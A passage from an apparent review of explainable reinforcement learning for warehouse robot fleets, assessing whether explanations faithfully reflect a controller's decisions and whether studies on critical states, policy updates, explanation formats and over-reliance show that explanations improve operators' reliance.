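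Consistent reasoning can still be unfaithful, because a model may write a sensible reason and compute its action separately. Testers can check for this by altering the reasoning. If they replace "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model should plan a right turn. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses a similar test, cutting the reasoning short or replacing it with neutral filler and checking whether the decision changes.

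Altering the text would reveal nothing about a narrator that is separate from the fleet controller, because the controller never reads it. Testers would have to change the traffic instead. For the sentence about Aisle 7, they could check that:

- the controller receives information about congestion at all
- the records show both the congestion and the change of route
- the robot usually keeps its original route when they rerun the moment without the congestion

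The last test needs many reruns if the controller makes random choices, as the MIT and Symbotic network does. If the robot detours in 90 of 100 reruns with the congestion and in 85 of 100 without it, congestion is not the main reason for the detour.

Narrators can also leave out real causes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares the factors that change a language model's decision with the factors the model mentions, and rewards the model when they match. Suppose tests show that congestion caused 300 of 1,000 detours, and the narrator attributes 400 to congestion, including 240 of those 300. Its congestion explanations would be right 60% of the time, and it would miss 20% of the detours that congestion caused. A coordinator who sent someone to clear the aisle after each congestion message would waste 40% of those trips.

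## Whether explanations improve operators' reliance

A coordinator could read an accurate congestion message and still send the technician to the wrong robot. The case for explanations assumes that they help operators rely on the controller more appropriately, but experiments can't show this if they only ask people about their trust or only test their understanding. A few experiments come closer by having people decide whether to take control from a policy, adopt a new version of it or let it work alone.

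### Showing people a policy's critical states

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) showed people a policy's critical states before asking when they would take control from it. A critical state is one where the choice of action matters a great deal. For example, a car is in a critical state when the car in front brakes hard and it has to slow down at once, but not when it can drift slightly to either side on an empty motorway without consequence.

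One formal definition uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choice over the available actions:

$$C_\pi=\{s\mid\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))<t\},\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

$C_\pi$ is the set of critical states and $t$ is a threshold. The entropy is 0.69 if a robot waits or drives on with equal probability, and 0.06 if it waits 99% of the time. With a threshold of 0.3, only the second state would be critical.

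The definition works only if the policy acts more or less at random when its choice of action matters little. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

The other definition uses action values:

$$C_\pi=\Big\{s\;\Big|\;\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t\Big\}$$

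where $|A|$ is the number of actions. HIGHLIGHTS, the method for selecting video clips, compares the best action with the worst, whereas this definition compares it with the average. Suppose a robot has five actions, four worth 3 points and one worth −7. The gap between best and worst is 10, but the gap between best and average is only 2. If one action is worth 3 and the other four −7, the first gap is still 10 and the second rises to 8. The comparison with the average therefore favours states where the robot has little room for error. Huang and colleagues found it more reliable than entropy, because a policy can sometimes earn the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

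Before using a policy, a person would check the list of its critical states for wrong actions, states that don't belong and important states that are missing. If they still decided to use the policy, they would know to take over in dangerous situations that it didn't treat as critical.

In a first experiment, 72 online participants judged a policy for the video game Pong. Five groups saw a set of critical states the researchers had assembled, with one fault or none. A sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six still scenes, two of them critical, and said whether they would take control.

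People who had seen the policy make a wrong move trusted it much less than those who had seen a faultless set (*p* < 0.0001), and took control significantly more often in one or two of the scenes. A missing critical state had no clear effect. This is a weakness, because a policy's failure to learn to watch for kneeling people would show up as a missing critical state. Nearly half of those who had seen a faultless set chose to take over in the critical scenes, although they had just seen the policy handle similar ones correctly.

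The main experiment used two policies trained to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator. Policy A had 10,000 rounds of training and policy B had 3,000. B crashed only about 9% more often, but it failed in a few simple situations that A handled. For each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, grouped the most critical 10% into ten clusters of similar states, and kept the most critical state from each cluster.

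Of 60 online participants, 20 saw the critical states. The others saw either a minute of ordinary driving or the policies' actions in random states. All 60 then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine still scenes, seven of them critical. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from policy B than from policy A (*p* = 0.001), while the other two groups made no significant distinction. Stated trust showed only a weak trend in the same direction, so a questionnaire about trust would not have captured most of the effect.

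This is decent evidence that critical states help people tell a better policy from a worse one, but weaker evidence that people then know when to override a particular policy. Across the seven critical scenes, people who had seen the critical states were less inclined than the others to take over from either policy. Policy B failed in at least two of those scenes, so some of their extra trust in it may have been misplaced.

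A coordinator could watch ten such clips before a shift. But Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer knows the task well enough to notice what is missing. That may not hold for a fleet of hundreds of robots, where even planning experts sometimes have little idea what a good solution looks like.

### Noticing that an update made things worse

A coordinator who has learned a policy's habits has to revise them after retraining, and the new version may be worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people notice. Formally, they have to judge whether

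$$V^H(\pi_{\text{new}})>V^H(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where $V^H$ is the expected total reward according to the user's own preferences. The experiment gave everyone the same preferences. An agent on a small grid earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step.

Each participant went through five rounds:

1. They watched the agent and corrected any moves they disagreed with.
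2. The software looked through policies trained in advance and picked the one that best matched all the corrections so far.
3. They watched the old and new policies side by side, then kept one of them.

One group watched the comparison on the board where they had given their corrections, and a second group watched it on a random board. A third group watched it on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call a *salient contrast*. A control group only read that the software had updated the agent, and had no choice about the new version. The analysis covered 280 people, with 62 to 76 in each group.

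When an update made the agent worse over a set of 18 boards, the salient-contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the original board (*p* = 0.0002). The original-board group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, although the researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. They did better on the original board itself, where they judged 89.8% of helpful updates correctly, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group.

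The *p*-values for these judgements are probably too small. The overall comparison used a Mann–Whitney test on groups of 73 and 62 people, which can't give a statistic above 4,526 if each person counts once. The reported statistic is 24,771, so the test seems to have treated each update as independent, although the same person judged several. A difference of 30 percentage points would probably still be statistically significant under a stricter test.

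The results on delegation are less clear. At the end, participants could let their agent play a round for a cash bonus or play it themselves. The salient-contrast group delegated most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group (one-sided *p* = 0.02). Within the salient-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than those who didn't (*p* = 0.006), which is consistent with appropriate reliance. But whether they were right to delegate also depends on how well they would have played themselves, and participants on average rated the agent below their own ability.

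To find the most revealing board, the software had to score both policies on the candidate boards, so anyone with those scores could already tell which policy did better by that measure. A warehouse with such scores could reject the worse version without asking anyone. Operators' judgement would be useful for goals that the score leaves out, such as shipping deadlines in the MIT and Symbotic system. But a traffic scene chosen because the policies differ in throughput might not show any difference in how well they meet deadlines.

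### Explanations that people like

In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw the original board rated their comparison higher on how well it showed the effect of their corrections than the salient-contrast group did (5.06 against 4.55, *p* = 0.042), even though it was less useful for spotting harmful updates. Two other experiments found a similar mismatch between ratings and usefulness.

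Paleja and colleagues, in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had people work with a robot in Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and made tools, and the person built a house from 89 parts. The screen showed either no explanation, a short status such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the small decision tree the robot was following, with the current path highlighted.

In a first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly helped them predict what it would do next. Neither significantly affected how well they perceived the current situation, presumably because they could already see the robot's view of the game.

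In a second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house with the robot as fast as they could. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built it alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with the tree or with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the screen also showed how the robot inferred what they were doing.

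The ratings didn't reflect this. Experts and novices together rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. Stated trust was also higher among those who saw only the robot's own policy. The explanation was perfectly faithful, because the tree on the screen controlled the robot. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a fair idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so the benefit of reading about it didn't justify the attention it took.

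The groups were small, and the researchers decided to divide participants into them only after seeing the data. Building time measures how well the team worked but doesn't show whether people relied on the robot at the right moments. Even so, the result is a reason to let experienced coordinators switch explanations off.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared different ways of presenting the same explanation. Their 231 online participants watched a simulated car on a motorway and predicted its next moves in four short videos. They then made the predictions again with the car's policy in front of them, as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a short program. The score was

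$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the person's confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who went from a wrong prediction with confidence 0.6 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 would gain 1.4 points.

People with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text (*p* < 0.001) and got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree, so a warehouse that chose a format by staff preference could easily choose the worse one. The texts did relatively better among people with less computer science experience, so the tree's advantage might be smaller for coordinators than for engineers.

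None of the formats significantly changed people's trust in the car. Half of the introductory videos ended with the car reaching a finish line and half with a crash, although the same policy was driving. People who saw the car succeed had a significantly better attitude toward it, but the video made no significant difference to their prediction scores. A coordinator who has just seen a robot crash may likewise dislike the controller without understanding it any less.

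### Accepting wrong advice

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a wrong decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people tasks from three datasets, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

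A short calculation shows how acceptance can rise without any effect on accuracy. Suppose a controller is right in a share $p$ of cases and an operator in a share $h$. An explanation leads the operator to accept an extra share $d$ of the controller's decisions, spread evenly over all cases. Accepting instead of overriding changes the outcome only when exactly one of them is right, so the share of right outcomes changes by

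$$d\left[P(\text{only the controller is right})-P(\text{only the operator is right})\right]=d\,(p-h)$$

If the operator and the controller are equally accurate, outcomes don't change, however persuasive the explanation is. If the controller is more accurate, outcomes improve even though the operator has learned nothing about which decisions to doubt. This may be why earlier studies, as Bansal and colleagues point out, found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was better than both the person and the best human-AI team.

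In the invented fleet with blocked aisles, the controller was right 91.5% of the time overall and the operator 85%. An explanation that raised acceptance by 10 percentage points everywhere would raise the overall share of right outcomes by 0.65 points. But it would lower the share by 2.5 points at blocked aisles, where the controller was right only 60% of the time. If researchers reported only the overall result, the explanation would look like a success.

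Warning people that the controller can be wrong doesn't seem to be enough, since most people who saw the original board accepted harmful updates despite such a warning. Showing people a mistake worked better. In the Pong experiment, a visible wrong move made people more willing to take over, and salient contrasts helped people reject bad updates. Both methods depend on finding the mistake beforehand, so the software would have no mistake to show at a blocked aisle that nobody has tested.

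*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people working with software agents, reports shortcomings in one alternative, confidence scores, and benefits from counterfactual explanations. In principle, a confidence score for each decision could tell the operator which decisions to doubt without anyone having to list the faults. But at the junction, "70% confident" would give the coordinator no hint of what to check, whereas the counterfactual explanation "would drive on if the technician were more than 7 metres away" directs attention to the technician.

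Explanations could also vary with the user. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) describes earlier results on explanations and performance as mixed. In its geography-guessing experiment, how much an explanation format helped depended on the user's experience and openness, a personality trait. A warehouse company could easily adapt explanations to experience, because it knows how long each coordinator has worked there. Adapting them to personality would require testing the staff, and one experiment with a guessing task does little to justify that.

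### A study with unusually large gains

Jaziri and Sassi (2025) report much more impressive results than any of these in *Explainable by Design*. They combined a neural network with a decision tree and two methods for showing which inputs mattered, for simulated driving and sepsis treatment. Their user study included 60 clinicians and 60 engineers.

| Measure | With built-in explanations | Ordinary network |
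|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Comprehension | 91.3% | 65.7% |
| Response time | 2.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 56 | 68 |

The design can't show that the explanations caused these differences, because the two controllers also behaved differently. The one with explanations completed about 4 percentage points fewer tasks, but its safety score was about 3 points higher. People might have trusted it more because it drove more safely.

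There are also inconsistencies in the reported data:

- The test statistic for trust implies three separate groups with a total of 120 people, while those for response time and workload imply that all 120 people used both systems.
- Participants rated the clarity of the explanations at 4.8 out of 7 for the ordinary network, which is supposed to be the version without explanations.
- In a comparison of the two professions, average trust is 11 for clinicians and 10 for engineers, on a scale that ends at 7.
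- The software kept 500,000 past steps for training according to the text, but a million according to the table of settings.
- The driving controller has continuous steering and braking, yet its learning method needs a fixed list of actions, and continuous actions appear again under future work.

Some of these may be typing errors, but together they make the figures hard to rely on. Jaziri and Sassi also don't report how often people accepted the controller's right decisions and rejected its wrong ones. Even if the numbers were correct, they would show that people felt more trust in the controller, not that they relied on it more appropriately.

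### From games to a warehouse

The more careful experiments differ from warehouse work in several ways:

| Experiment | Participants | Controller | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, driving | 60 online workers | One car, trained by RL | Willingness to take control in still scenes |
| Solomon and colleagues | 280 online participants | One agent, trained by RL | Choices between two policies, and one decision to delegate |
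| Paleja and colleagues, building | 30 people aged 18 to 23 | One robot with hand-written rules | Time to build a house |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 231 online workers | One car with hand-written rules | Predictions of the car's next moves |

None of the participants supervised a fleet. Someone supervising a single car or robot knows which machine to watch, but a coordinator with 200 robots first has to work out which one needs attention. A good explanation of robot 41 doesn't help if the trouble started with robot 7. In the two experiments with hand-written rules, the explanations were also faithful to the controller because the researchers could display the exact policy. An explanation of a large network might be wrong as well as distracting.

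Training could change the results in either direction. A coordinator who knows the building might notice a false explanation that a newcomer would accept, but might also gain less from a true one, as the Minecraft experts did. Most experiments on appropriate reliance have used novices, so they provide little evidence about which effect is larger.

Time pressure also affects whether explanations help. Huang and colleagues showed people still scenes, so participants didn't have to react while the car was moving. In the Minecraft experiment, people worked under time pressure, and reading explanations slowed the experts down. A coordinator with forty seconds at a junction is in a similar position to the Minecraft players, but may also have several other robots that need attention at the same time.

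The sessions were short too. The median participant spent about 25 minutes on the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, and Tambwekar and Gombolay's took 18 minutes on average. Neither was long enough to show whether coordinators would learn which messages to ignore over months of work, or stop reading them altogether.

Mistakes may also be much rarer in a warehouse than in an experiment. In the control group of the policy-update experiment, about 35% of updates failed to improve the agent over the full set of boards. Suppose people reject 72.7% of bad updates and wrongly reject a share $f$ of good ones. If a share $q$ of updates are bad, reviewing them gives more right choices than accepting everything only if

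$$0.727\,q>(1-q)f$$

If 35% of updates are bad ($q$ = 35%), people could wrongly reject up to 39% of good updates and still gain more from rejecting bad updates than they lose. If only 5% were bad, the limit would be 3.8%. A display that helped in the experiment could therefore do harm in a warehouse where bad updates are rare, unless a bad update did far more damage than delaying a good one.

None of these experiments took place at a working site. Research on RL for defence and security, which also involves trained users and serious consequences, adds little evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review, describes explaining a policy to decision makers as "almost unexplored". Most of the systems it covers were theoretical, and over half of the articles didn't test their policies empirically.

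A warehouse could run a field test by showing explanations on randomly chosen shifts. Engineers would log every takeover and later rerun the traffic in a simulator to judge whether each one was justified. If coordinators correctly take over in 50% of the blocked-aisle cases that need it, the company would need about 93 such cases with explanations and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. A busy site might collect them within weeks, but if the same three coordinators handled them all, the results would mostly reflect how those three people work.
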